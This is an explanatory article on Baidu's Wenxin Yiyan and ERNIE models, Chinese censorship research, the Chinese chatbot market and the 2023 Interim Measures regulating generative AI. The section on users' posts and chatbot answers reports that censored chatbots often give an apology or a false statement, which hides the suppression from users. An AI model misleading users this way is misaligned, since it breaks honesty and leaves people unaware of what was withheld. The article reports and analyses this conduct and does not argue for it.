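# Wenxin Yiyan and other Chinese language models: how China regulates generative AI services and what this does to their writing

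## What is Wenxin Yiyan, and who regulates services like it?

Wenxin Yiyan, known in English as ERNIE Bot, is a chatbot from Baidu, the company that runs China's best-known search engine. Baidu opened it to invited testers on 16 March 2023 and to the public on 31 August 2023, after Chinese regulators had approved it. In September 2024 Baidu changed its Chinese name to Wenxiaoyan. The chatbot runs on ERNIE, a family of language models that Baidu has developed since 2019. It is a good main example because it was among the first products to pass China's approval system for generative AI (software that produces new text, images or sound), so its history overlaps with that of the rules. Journalists were also asking it politically awkward questions within days of its first showing.

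### How a chatbot produces text

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. The program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Because the choice of token is usually partly random, the same question can get different answers each time it is asked. For this reason, Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, used 100 separate conversations to put their 145 questions to most of the models they tested.

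The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and gradually adjust its parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token. The model learns grammar and facts this way, along with the text's biases and omissions. If censors have removed accounts of a protest from the Chinese web, a model trained on that web has less information to draw on when someone asks about the protest.

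After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. They first train it on example conversations with good replies. Then people rate alternative replies to the same request, and more training adjusts the model's parameters to make the kinds of replies that scored well more likely. A company can use this stage to make the model polite or good at arithmetic, or to make it decline certain requests or answer them in a particular wording.

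Hidden instructions and filters also shape what the user reads, without changing the model's parameters. The operator usually places instructions before the user's message that set the model's role and list subjects to avoid. Separate filter programs may also check the message before it reaches the model and the reply before it reaches the user. A filter can be a simple list of forbidden words or another trained model. It can block the question, replace the answer with a stock phrase or end the conversation.

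A model is a trained network, made up of its parameters. A service is the product a company builds around a model, with its instructions, filters, accounts and interface. Wenxin Yiyan is a service that runs on ERNIE models. Pan and Xu sent their questions through an API, a connection that lets a programmer's software query a model directly, and they caution that people using the consumer app may see different results. When they tested by hand, they found that single responses, whole conversations and user accounts could be blocked. On Wenxin Yiyan, certain prompts brought up a message suggesting that the user change the topic and start a new conversation, and the old conversation then disappeared from the chat history. The software around the model does this deletion, since a language model only produces text.

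The distinction matters most once people can run a model outside the company's service. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, point out that a restriction in the service applies only to that provider's own service, while a restriction trained into the parameters is present in every copy. Someone who downloads a model therefore avoids only the first kind. The two can be hard to tell apart from the outside, and Liu and colleagues say their own experiments cannot separate them.

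### The state sets the limits and companies enforce them

Baidu has left out of its search results what the authorities do not want people to find since long before it built a chatbot. Across the Chinese internet, the state decides what is off limits, and the companies that run websites and apps have to find and remove it at their own expense. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) reported that a single site might employ up to 1,000 censors, and that the authorities could fine or shut down a site that failed to comply.

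The same three political scientists later went through the process themselves by setting up a Chinese social media site, closed to everyone but their own team, for *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (2014). They asked the software supplier's support staff how to keep the site within the rules, and the staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From that ratio, King and colleagues estimated that Chinese firms employed between 50,000 and 75,000 censors, not counting the government's own. The software gave site owners many ways to censor, such as holding back posts by keyword, user, forum or hour of the day. The state apparently let firms choose their methods as long as they achieved the required results.

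It said less about exactly what was allowed. Some guidance arrives as direct orders. China Digital Times, on its page *Cyberspace Administration of China*, describes 718 leaked instructions on managing content that the video platform LeTV received between March 2017 and March 2020, or roughly two every three days. But the people King and colleagues interviewed also described great uncertainty about what the rules required, especially at small sites without government connections. King and colleagues suggest that this vagueness may sometimes be useful to the state, since people are more cautious when they don't know exactly what is forbidden.

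The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) supervises the companies and is the lead regulator of generative AI services. *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, traces the CAC to an office that the State Council, China's cabinet, set up in 2011 within the propaganda system to manage online content and punish websites. Since 2018 the CAC has been directly under the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party, as one institution with a state name and a Party name. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department. The CAC writes rules, grants licences and imposes punishments, and laws passed in 2016 and 2021 extended its authority beyond content to cybersecurity and personal data.

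The CAC can impose heavy penalties. In 2022, it fined the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion for data violations and withheld the full decision on national security grounds. The case did not involve censorship. The CAC's published decisions give companies limited insight into its reasoning, and DigiChina notes that the agency does not publish its internal structure or budget either.

### What the censors removed

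King and colleagues tested whether Chinese censors target criticism of the government first. They downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese sites in the first half of 2011, before the censors reached them, and later checked which were gone. They collected about 3.7 million posts in 85 topic areas and drew some 127,000 at random for closer analysis. On average, about 13% of posts disappeared.

King and colleagues compared two explanations of what censors remove. Under the "state critique" theory, censors remove criticism of the state, its leaders or its policies. Under the theory of "collective action potential", they remove posts tied to events that could bring people together under somebody other than the government, whatever opinion the posts express. The researchers found 87 sudden bursts of discussion and traced each to the event behind it. An event counted as having collective action potential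 if it involved protest or crowds outside the internet, concerned people who had organised such action before, or touched on nationalist feeling of a kind that had led to protest in the past.

The results strongly favoured the second theory. For three such events (the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei, protests in Inner Mongolia, and bombings in the city of Fuzhou by a man angry about housing demolition), censors removed about 80% of the posts that took a side, whether they supported or criticised the government. For three sensitive subjects that were unlikely to draw crowds (the one-child policy, corruption policy and rising food prices), they removed about 10%, again on both sides. A post accusing the officials of one named city of greed and of all keeping mistresses stayed online. But censors heavily targeted a rumour, after the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, that iodised salt protects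 against radiation. The rumour had no political content, but it had sent people in Zhejiang province rushing to the shops. The two exceptions to the pattern were pornography and criticism of the censors, which were removed at a high rate all the time.

This first study could only observe posts that had appeared online, and many sites review posts before publishing them. In 2013, King and colleagues ran an experiment in which they wrote 1,200 posts, some for and some against the government, and submitted them to 100 sites, assigning posts to accounts at random. Writing about a collective-action event instead of another current event raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. Whether a post supported or opposed the government made no clear difference. The effect did not extend to a protest that took place only online or to the annual democracy march in Hong Kong.

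The experiment also showed that automatic screening worked poorly. Sites held 40% of the submitted posts for review, and 63% of those never appeared. But the screening, which apparently relied on keywords, was bad at identifying posts about collective action. It even caught posts praising a new anti-corruption policy, seemingly because they contained the word "corruption". The system was selective because people read posts one at a time.

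These findings rest on data from 2011 to 2013, and they don't show that criticism will always be allowed. In 2020 the CAC told platforms to resist "negative" information as well as illegal information, and in September 2025 it began a campaign against posts with a "negative outlook on life", even though such posts are far from calls to protest. The authorities probably still treat organising as more dangerous than complaining, so researchers can test whether a chatbot refuses to help people organise more often than it refuses to voice an opinion.

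### What "core socialist values" means

The Interim Measures, the rules for generative AI services in force since August 2023, require that generated content uphold "core socialist values". The phrase refers to an official list of twelve words. The Center for Strategic Translation, in *Core Socialist Values*, sets them out in three groups:

- for the nation: prosperity and strength, democracy, civilised behaviour, harmony
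- for society: freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law
- for the individual: patriotism, dedication, integrity, friendship

Schools hang the list on classroom walls and officials recite it in speeches. According to the Center, Party leaders wanted it to fill a moral vacuum they saw in a newly rich society and make citizens less receptive to liberal ideas from abroad.

Several of the words could appear in a Western constitution, but Gow stresses in *The Core Socialist Values* that the Party uses them in a markedly different sense. "Democracy", for example, does not include parties competing for power. In 2011 Wu Bangguo, the head of China's legislature, ruled out parties taking turns in office, saying this would risk "an abyss of internal disorder". So a text upholds core socialist values if it stays within the Party's account of what is good for China and does not recommend a rival one.

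The Party has also asked for content that promotes its values. Its *Opinions Concerning Fostering and Practicing the Socialist Core Value View* (2013), in DigiChina's translation, instructs the media to give "mistaken viewpoints" no channel and also calls for using "positive voices and advanced culture to occupy the online battlefield". A chatbot that only avoided awkward subjects would meet the first demand but not the second. Neither demand gives engineers much detail. Nobody can tell from "harmony" or "friendship" whether a given paragraph about land seizures is acceptable, so the company has to write its own working rules.

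### Users' posts and machine-written answers

As with social media, the state leaves enforcement for chatbots to the companies that run them. Social media platforms decide whether users' posts may stay up, while chatbot companies are responsible for what their own products write.

Liu and colleagues describe how restricting a chatbot differs from moderating a platform. A platform has a finite stock of posts, but a chatbot's restrictions have to cover every request anyone might make, in every possible phrasing. They also affect work that moderation never touched, such as drafting a letter, translating a leaflet or planning a meeting, which the user may not intend to publish. Outsiders also see much less. King and colleagues could count deleted posts because each had been public for a while, but only the person who asked sees a chatbot's refusal. Even that person may miss it. Pan and Xu observe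 that a chatbot usually gives some reply, perhaps an apology or a false statement, which makes the suppression harder to recognise than a blocked page.

Chatbot output also has to be censored faster than social media posts. Most deletions on social media came within about a day of posting, which left time for a person to review the posts. A chatbot answers in seconds, so companies have to rely on the model's training or an automatic filter. Language models can distinguish meanings far better than the keyword lists of 2013 could, but they may not apply the state's distinctions as finely as its human censors did, and there is reason to doubt that companies would want them to. A government that leaves complaints online can learn, for example, which local officials people hate. A chatbot company gains no such information by letting its product criticise the government, and it is penalised if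 an answer goes wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore expect companies to censor more than the state's own censors do, and to refuse some plain criticism that carries little risk of causing protests.

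## How have Baidu's models and their Chinese rivals developed?

Baidu began developing ERNIE in 2019, four years before China introduced rules for generative AI. The early models mostly sorted and labelled text, such as by judging whether a review was favourable or picking out the names of people and places. Baidu released its chatbot in 2023. It has since reversed its position on charging for the service and on keeping its models proprietary, largely in response to its rivals.

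### ERNIE before the chatbot

ERNIE stands for "Enhanced Representation through Knowledge Integration". When Baidu built the first ERNIE, developers often trained models by hiding random words in a sentence and having the model fill the gaps. In Chinese this can be too easy. If one of the three characters in the name of the city of Harbin is hidden, the model can guess it from the other two without learning anything about the city. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021) explain in *ERNIE 3.0* that the first ERNIE had to fill in whole names and phrases instead, which forced it to use the rest of the passage. ERNIE 2.0 added exercises on longer stretches of text, such as putting shuffled pieces of a paragraph back in order.

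ERNIE 3.0 followed in July 2021, with 10 billion parameters. It was partly a response to GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that the American company OpenAI had released the year before. Sun and colleagues thought that models like GPT-3 were limited by learning only from plain text, which doesn't set out facts in an organised form. They also thought that predicting text strictly from left to right suited writing better than understanding. To classify a document, for instance, it helps to look at the words on both sides of a gap. They therefore built ERNIE 3.0 as a large shared network, which learned general features of the language, with two smaller networks on top. One of these read in both directions and handled understanding, and the other worked from left to right and handled writing.

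Sun and colleagues took the facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as two entities and the relation between them. An entry might link the author Lu Xun to *The True Story of Ah Q* by the relation "wrote". The training program paired an entry with an encyclopedia sentence that mentioned both entities, then hid either the relation or some words of the sentence. The model had to work out a hidden relation from the sentence, and it could use the database entry to help recover hidden words. Sun and colleagues meant this training to improve the model's memory for facts and its reasoning.

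The pairing was rough because a sentence can mention both Lu Xun and the story, in a remark about a translation for example, without stating who wrote it. The graph also supplied only 0.7 billion of the roughly 540 billion tokens, though Baidu gave them ten times the normal weight. Web pages supplied 315 billion tokens and novels 96 billion. ERNIE 3.0 therefore learned mostly from ordinary text, much of it from an already censored web.

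The finished model beat earlier ones on 54 Chinese tests. On 3 July 2021, its English version took first place on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding problems, scoring 90.6% against 89.8% for humans. The model combined a larger size, more text and the knowledge graph, so these results don't show how much the graph alone contributed. In December 2021 Baidu presented a larger successor. *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (2021) compares the two on nine Chinese tests in which each model saw only a few worked examples. The larger model did better on all nine, by 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points.

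### The launch and the wait for approval

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Baidu presented Wenxin Yiyan on 16 March 2023. The demonstration looked live but was recorded, and Baidu's shares fell by 10% that day. They rose by 14% the next day, after analysts at Citigroup and Bank of America tried the chatbot and gave it good first reviews.

Some accounts say this first version had 10 billion parameters and was trained on 4 terabytes of data. Those are the figures for ERNIE 3.0, which Baidu had described 20 months earlier, so they may not apply to the model people were using.

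For the next five and a half months, only people Baidu had invited could use the chatbot, because a public launch needed the regulators' approval. In June 2023 Baidu released ERNIE 3.5, which reviewers judged slightly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. The Interim Measures came into force on 15 August, and Baidu opened Wenxin Yiyan to everyone on 31 August. The wait probably hurt Baidu less than it would have hurt a company elsewhere, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China and Baidu's domestic rivals needed approval too.

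Baidu unveiled ERNIE 4.0 on 17 October 2023 and began charging for it on 1 November, with a monthly subscription of 59.90 yuan (about US$8). ERNIE 3.5 remained free. In January 2024 Samsung chose ERNIE for the AI features of the Galaxy S24 phones it sold in China, and in June Baidu added ERNIE 4.0 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version.

Baidu reported 100 million users in December 2023, 200 million in April 2024 and 300 million in June 2024. These figures appear to be running totals of everyone who had ever signed up. Such totals can only rise, and they include people who tried the chatbot once and never came back. The number of monthly active users, meaning people who open an app at least once in a given month, is a better measure of current use.

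When Baidu renamed the chatbot in September 2024, the company also began to present it as a search assistant. This change brought the chatbot closer to Baidu's main business and to the advertising that funds that business.

### Why Baidu stopped charging and released its weights

By then it was getting hard to charge for a language model in China. In May 2024 DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou that had grown out of a hedge fund, offered developers a model at a small fraction of the usual price. ByteDance and Alibaba cut their own prices within weeks, and Baidu made two of its smaller ERNIE models free for developers. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before answering. Anyone could chat with R1 for free or download its weights, while Baidu was still charging 59.90 yuan a month for a closed model.

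Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, had repeatedly argued that only closed models made commercial sense, according to ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026). On a call with investors in February 2025, however, he cited DeepSeek as proof that releasing a model's weights can greatly help it spread.

Baidu made the chatbot free on 16 March 2025, exactly two years after its launch and earlier than planned. On the same day, it introduced ERNIE 4.5 and its own reasoning model, ERNIE X1. It released cheaper and faster Turbo versions of both in April and published the weights of ERNIE 4.5 in June.

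Making the chatbot free left Baidu's filters in place, but anyone who downloads ERNIE 4.5 can run it without them.

### How the newest models work

Free chatbots and models that companies hope others will adopt both have to be cheap to run. Baidu keeps the cost down with a design called mixture of experts. A conventional ("dense") model uses every parameter to compute every token. In a mixture of experts, most layers contain many small sub-networks, the "experts", and a router that selects which of them process each token. The experts are not assigned subjects but specialise during training, not always in ways that a person would recognise.

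*ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) describes a model that Baidu released in November 2026. The model has 43 layers, and all but the first contain 512 experts each. For any given token, each of these layers uses ten of its experts, and one further expert processes every token. The model has 280 billion parameters, of which 14 billion, or 5%, are active for any one token. Different tokens may use different experts, so a long answer uses far more than 5% of the model.

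The amount of arithmetic for each token is therefore closer to that of a 14-billion-parameter model than a 280-billion-parameter one. The model still needs memory for all its parameters, because the computer has to keep every expert ready. ChinaTechNews lists two number formats in which Baidu published the weights. The more compact one uses a byte for each parameter, so the model takes up about 280 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary home computer can hold in memory. Anyone can download the model, but in practice the people who run it have access to a server.

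Routers can also choose badly. Baidu found that a single router's scores were only weakly related to how useful each expert was, especially in the middle and later layers. An expert that the router passes over isn't trained on that token, so the router's mistake goes uncorrected and tends to reinforce itself. ERNIE 5.5 Flash uses several routers that score the experts jointly. An expert can then be selected because one router scores it very highly or because several score it moderately highly, and Baidu reports that the combined scores match usefulness noticeably better.

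The much larger ERNIE 5.0 came a year earlier. Baidu first showed it in November 2025 (Yicai Global, *Chinese Internet Giant Baidu Turns Profits Into USD1.6 Billion Loss*), and its results for the last quarter of 2025 list an updated version from January 2026. Baidu said the model has 2.4 trillion parameters. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (Baidu's ERNIE Team, 2026) puts the share active for any one token at under 3%, which is at most about 72 billion parameters, or roughly five times as many as in ERNIE 5.5 Flash.

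ERNIE 5.0 handles text, images, audio and video. The ERNIE Team trained it on all four from the start, whereas developers often train such a model on text first and add separate parts for pictures or sound later. ERNIE 5.0 turns all four into tokens and sends them to the same pool of experts. Baidu's earlier models had kept separate experts for different kinds of material. The experts in ERNIE 5.0 still specialised, but mainly by task and less by whether the input was words or pictures.

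The ERNIE Team also repeatedly switched off parts of the network during pretraining, so that smaller versions learned alongside the full model in the same training run. A version with 36% of the total parameters and 54% of the usual number of active parameters performed almost as well as the full model. This lets Baidu offer models to customers with very different budgets without training each size separately.

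ERNIE 5.1 appeared in the spring of 2026, and Baidu released ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base on 5 November. Baidu trained the newer model on 33.5 trillion tokens, about 60 times as many as it used for ERNIE 3.0. The model can take in up to a million tokens at once, enough for several long novels. To reduce the computation this requires, six out of every seven layers use only a summary of distant text, in which each block of 128 tokens is compressed into a single entry. The remaining layers can still look up individual tokens. 第一财经's *百度开源最新基座模型文心5.5 Flash Base* (2026) reported the best results for a model of its size on several tests, including tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.

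"Base" in the name means that Baidu published the model as it stood after pretraining, but before the later training that teaches a model how to answer people. On 24 November the company also released the weights of a Preview version with that later training. TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026) describes extra training for programming, office work and multi-step tasks. The Preview version has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use, change and sell it freely, while separate terms apply to the Base version.

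With the two releases, researchers can put the same question to ERNIE 5.5 Flash before and after its later training, with no filter applied, and see what changed. The comparison can't show what Baidu left out of the pretraining text, because both versions learned from the same text.

### Baidu among its rivals

Baidu has not kept its early lead. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, runs Doubao, which now has by far the most users in China. The e-commerce company Alibaba uses the name Qwen for both its models and its chatbot. DeepSeek has a popular app as well as its open-weight models. Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, makes Kimi, and Zhipu, a spin-off from Tsinghua University, makes the GLM models. Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, has a chatbot called Yuanbao.

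Two research firms, QuestMobile and Xsignal, publish estimates of how many people use these products. *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告* (杨, 2026) gives QuestMobile's estimates of monthly users for September 2026. *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声* (金融界, 2026) reports how often the average user opened each app that month. The Xsignal figures are for July 2026 and come from *AI App月报* (杜 and 罗, 2026), a monthly review in the newspaper Beijing News.

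| Chatbot | Company | Monthly users, QuestMobile, September 2026 | Uses per user, QuestMobile, September 2026 | Monthly users, Xsignal, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | ByteDance | 419 million | 72.0 | 529 million |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 158 million | under 20 | 177 million |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 123 million | 65.9 | 139 million |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | – | 26.2 | 42 million |
| Yuanbao | Tencent | – | 38.7 | – |
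| Wenxin Yiyan | Baidu | – | under 20 | – |

The two firms' figures for Doubao differ by more than 100 million users. *AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026), a review of the first half of the year, combines users of Doubao's app and website, while QuestMobile's figure covers the app. This difference may explain part of the gap. Both firms nevertheless put Doubao far ahead of Qwen, and Qwen ahead of DeepSeek.

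Wenxin Yiyan is missing from the top of these lists. 凤凰网's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026) reproduces QuestMobile's ranking for the first half of 2026, in which DeepSeek came third with 130 million monthly users. Baidu's chatbot must therefore have had fewer, two years after Baidu announced 300 million users in total. Its remaining users opened it fewer than 20 times in September 2026, less than a third as often as Doubao's users opened Doubao.

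Monthly user figures are also unreliable, because promotions can temporarily inflate them. During the Spring Festival of 2026, Chinese companies handed out cash and advertised heavily to attract chatbot users. Qwen went from 72 million monthly users in January to 322 million in February, by Xsignal's count, then fell to between 170 and 190 million after the promotion ended. The number of uses per person is harder to inflate this way, and on that measure DeepSeek is much closer to Doubao. In September, DeepSeek's users spent slightly longer in the app than Doubao's, at 136.7 minutes against 132.5. Doubao's lead therefore comes mostly from having more users.

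A strong new model can also attract users. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and it ranked first for front-end programming on Arena, a website where people compare models' work and vote for the better one. K3 scored 1,679 points, ahead of the American models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi's monthly users rose by 62% that month. Demand exceeded what Moonshot's computers could handle, and on 19 July the company stopped accepting new subscribers so that it could serve existing ones.

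App statistics also leave out developers who run DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM or ERNIE models on their own machines or build them into other products. Zhipu in particular does much of its business with companies and developers, so the size of its app audience is a poor measure of how widely people use GLM.

Baidu reaches many people with ERNIE through its search app rather than its separate chatbot. The Baidu App had 604 million monthly users in September 2026, though most of them presumably come to search. The app's ERNIE Assistant had more than 12 million daily users, according to StatementDog's summary of Baidu's investor call on the third quarter of 2025, *百度 (BIDU) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. Yicai Global reported the same 12 million as paying subscribers, probably by mistake, since Baidu had dropped its fee for the chatbot that spring.

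The search app is losing users too. It had 708 million a year earlier, according to 中国商报's *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026). Baidu's advertising revenue fell 22% year on year in the third quarter of 2026. AI applications brought in 2.6 billion yuan, about the same as the year before. The growth came from renting out computing power and related cloud services for AI, where revenue rose 94% to 8.2 billion yuan.

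This helps explain why Baidu reversed course and released open weights. A developer who downloads ERNIE pays Baidu nothing, but may later rent Baidu's machines to run it. It is hard to tell how many cloud customers Baidu has gained this way, and demand for AI computing would probably have lifted its cloud business anyway. But Baidu had little left to protect by keeping its models closed, because its chatbot had become free and fallen behind its rivals.

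## What does the law require of a generative AI service, and what happens to those that break it?

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures, 24 articles that the CAC and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. A company that offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China must keep banned content out of the chatbot's answers, and stop and report any that gets through. If the chatbot could influence public opinion, the company must also complete a security assessment. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules, but in the cases they have publicised, they have mostly removed apps and posts or had companies improve their filters.

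The Measures rank below statutes, which China's legislature can take years to pass. The CAC went from a first draft to the final text in three months, relying on older laws for many of the definitions and most of the penalties. The word "interim" in the title suggests that the government expects to revise the rules.

### The rules before ChatGPT

Chinese regulators already had much of the vocabulary they needed in rules on online content from 2020, which distinguish between people who produce content, platforms that carry it and people who use it. Chinese law generally holds producers directly liable for what they publish, but a platform is liable only if it knew, or should have known, about the violation.

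In 2021 the CAC and other agencies issued rules on recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose which post or video a person sees next. The rules give users the right to switch recommendations off. Services with "public opinion properties" or a capacity for "social mobilisation" must also file details of their algorithms with the CAC, and update the filing within ten days of a change. These are services that could shape what people think or bring them together to act. The capacity for social mobilisation closely resembles what King and colleagues called collective action potential.

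Rules on "deep synthesis" followed in 2022. The term covers software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video, and regulators preferred it to the more charged word "deepfake". Providers had to review content, counter rumours and label some of their software's output. Some Chinese legal commentators thought these rules already covered the content risks of chatbots. But the rules treated the provider more like a platform than an author, and the Interim Measures changed that.

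### How the draft changed

The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. Article 4 required generated content to be "true and accurate", in the translation by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. No company could have promised that, since a language model can produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one. Read literally, the draft would have put a company in breach whenever its chatbot made a factual error, such as getting a date wrong.

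The final version instead requires "effective measures", depending on the type of service, to make the service more transparent and its output more accurate and reliable. *Comparative Analysis of China's New Generative AI Regulations*, by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, compares the two clauses and attributes the change to criticism of the draft. The new wording makes a company responsible for its efforts, so after a wrong answer it can defend itself by pointing to the tests it ran and the corrections it made.

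The full English text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a copy of China Law Translate's version in a database of AI legislation, differs from the draft in several other ways:

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, as well as services to the mainland public | Services to the mainland public |
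| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that the data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Banned output | Providers must filter it and prevent a repeat within three months, by retraining for example | Providers must promptly stop and remove it, correct the model by retraining or similar means, and report it |
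| Security assessment | Every product, before public launch | Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Users | Providers must require real identities and may not profile users | No such clauses |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if a provider refuses to make corrections or the case is serious | No fines specific to the Measures |

*China's censors back down on generative AI*, by the Berlin research institute MERICS, counts the Measures among the most heavily amended rules in the CAC's history. Sun and Zeng suggest in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* that feedback from companies including Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime may have influenced the text. The government also had reasons to soften it, because the bodies that issued the final version with the CAC included some whose job is to promote the technology, such as the ministries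 responsible for science and industry and the country's economic planning agency. Three largely new articles encourage innovation, shared computing resources and international cooperation.

Some of the changes relax the rules less than they appear to. Sun and Zeng count the end of the three-month rule as a relaxation, and it did remove the duty to guarantee that banned output would not return. But Article 14 still lists retraining among the measures a provider should take, and "promptly" could mean much less than three months. Article 14 also requires providers to report the output to the authorities, which the draft did not.

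The CAC added some items to the list of banned content. It replaced the draft's ban on content that might upset the economic or social order with bans on content that endangers "national security and interests" or harms the nation's image. The CAC conceded much more on accuracy, research and fines, which had worried engineers and investors, than on politics.

### Which services the Measures cover

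Article 2 limits the Measures to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. A company, university or public cultural body may develop and use generative AI outside these rules if it does not offer a service to that public. MERICS cites a model that helps with medical diagnosis and one that automates an industrial process as examples. A bank that runs a chatbot only for its own staff would probably be exempt too.

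The exemption also covers a laboratory that trains a model and never releases it. But once the laboratory turns the model into a public chatbot, Article 7 applies to the data used to train it. A company that hopes to launch a product therefore has good reason to follow the rules from the start, because repeating the pretraining would be expensive.

Article 22 defines a provider to include anyone who offers generative AI through an API. A small company can't avoid the Measures by building its app on somebody else's model, and the company that supplies the model is also a provider. The Measures do not mention publishing model weights. Someone who downloads ERNIE 4.5 and runs it privately does not offer a service to the public, but would become a provider by putting a chatbot built on it online for people in China.

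The Measures cover foreign companies that serve people in mainland China, but not Chinese companies that offer a chatbot only to people abroad. The CAC cannot easily punish a foreign company, so Article 20 lets it ask other agencies to take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking access. Sun and Zeng describe why the CAC might want this power: OpenAI did not accept registrations from China, but ready-made ChatGPT accounts were on sale on the shopping site Taobao soon after the chatbot's release.

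### What a chatbot must not write

Article 4 begins with the duty to uphold core socialist values, which the Party interprets in its own way. A list of banned content follows. In a copy of the Chinese text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2024), the article forbids generating content that:

- incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system
- endangers national security and interests, or harms the nation's image
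- incites separatism, or undermines national unity and social stability
- promotes terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred or ethnic discrimination
- is violent or obscene
- is false and harmful

The list ends with everything else that laws and regulations prohibit, so a company has to look well beyond the Measures to find out what is illegal.

Regulators in many countries would recognise the ban on promoting terrorism, but it is much harder to tell what counts as harming the nation's image. Article 4 makes no exception for true statements, so an accurate account of a famine or a police shooting could be banned. The last item on the list is milder than in the draft, which banned "false information" of any kind. The final wording can be read to ban only information that is both false and harmful, in which case a chatbot's mistake about the height of a mountain would not violate it.

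The rest of Article 4 requires providers to take effective measures against discrimination, including by ethnicity, belief, sex, age, profession and health. They must respect intellectual property and may not use their data or algorithms to create a monopoly. They must also respect other people's privacy, reputation and likeness, and must not endanger anyone's physical or mental health.

These duties apply to "the provision and use" of generative AI, whereas the draft mentioned only provision. Sun and Zeng conclude that users now share the duty to avoid banned content. The Measures set out no separate penalties for users, but Article 21 refers to other laws under which the police can punish them.

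### Training data and responsibility for output

Providers must obtain data and underlying models from lawful sources. They need a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal information, and they may not infringe copyright. They must also improve the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of the data. These goals can conflict with Article 4. For example, adding foreign newspapers to a collection of Chinese web pages would make it more diverse, but would also bring in accounts of Chinese politics that the model must not repeat.

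Article 8 covers the people who label or rate examples during training. The provider must give them clear, specific rules that comply with the Measures, train them to understand the law, and check samples of their work. The content rules can therefore affect the model's parameters through the raters' work, for example if a company has them give lower ratings to replies about an illegal protest.

Article 9 makes providers responsible for their models' output "as the producers of online information content". If Baidu's chatbot writes a banned essay, the law treats Baidu as the essay's producer, even if a user asked for it. Baidu acts as a platform, not a producer, when its search engine links to such an essay.

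Sun and Zeng think the extent of this responsibility remains unclear. The older rules were written for people and organisations that deliberately create or publish content, whereas a chatbot company doesn't know what its product will write until a user types something. Critics in China have also objected that providers now carry the duties of both a producer and a platform. One argument for treating them this way is that the company chose the training data and adjusted the model, so it had a hand in every answer. But a user who spends an hour coaxing a chatbot into breaking its rules surely bears some of the responsibility.

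Article 9 also requires providers to have a service agreement with registered users. Zhong Lun expects providers to use these agreements to pass some of the risk to users. Sun and Zeng doubt that a contract could shift all of it, because the provider's responsibility comes from the law.

Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, stop transmitting it or remove it, correct the model by retraining or similar means, and tell the authorities. A filter can block a particular sentence within minutes, but retraining takes longer and the result is less certain.

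Article 14 also requires the provider to warn users who do something illegal with the service, limit their access or cut them off. The provider must keep records and report them to the authorities. A person who asks a chatbot for help with a banned leaflet therefore risks losing access and being reported.

Other articles protect users. Providers may not collect personal information they don't need, and must deal promptly with users' requests to see, correct or delete their data. They must guard against minors becoming dependent on the service. They must also run a complaints system and tell people how long a reply will take. Anyone may report a service to the authorities for breaking the rules. The Measures give users no specific way to appeal when a company wrongly blocks a question or suspends an account.

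### Services that can influence public opinion

Article 17 requires services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2021 rules. In practice, these steps have become an approval procedure that includes tests of the model's answers.

The Measures set no threshold for this category, such as a number of users. A general chatbot that can explain the news and draft a petition surely qualifies, but a tool that removes the background from photographs probably doesn't. By 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the Measures took effect, eleven companies had reportedly completed their filings and received approval. Sun and Zeng could not tell whether all eleven had been obliged to file, and suggest that some may have done so voluntarily to reduce their risk.

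Regulators can still inspect a service after it launches. Under Article 19, they can ask a provider to explain where its training data came from, how its raters worked and how its algorithms function, and the provider must give them technical and data support. Inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential.

### Penalties and the effect of vague wording

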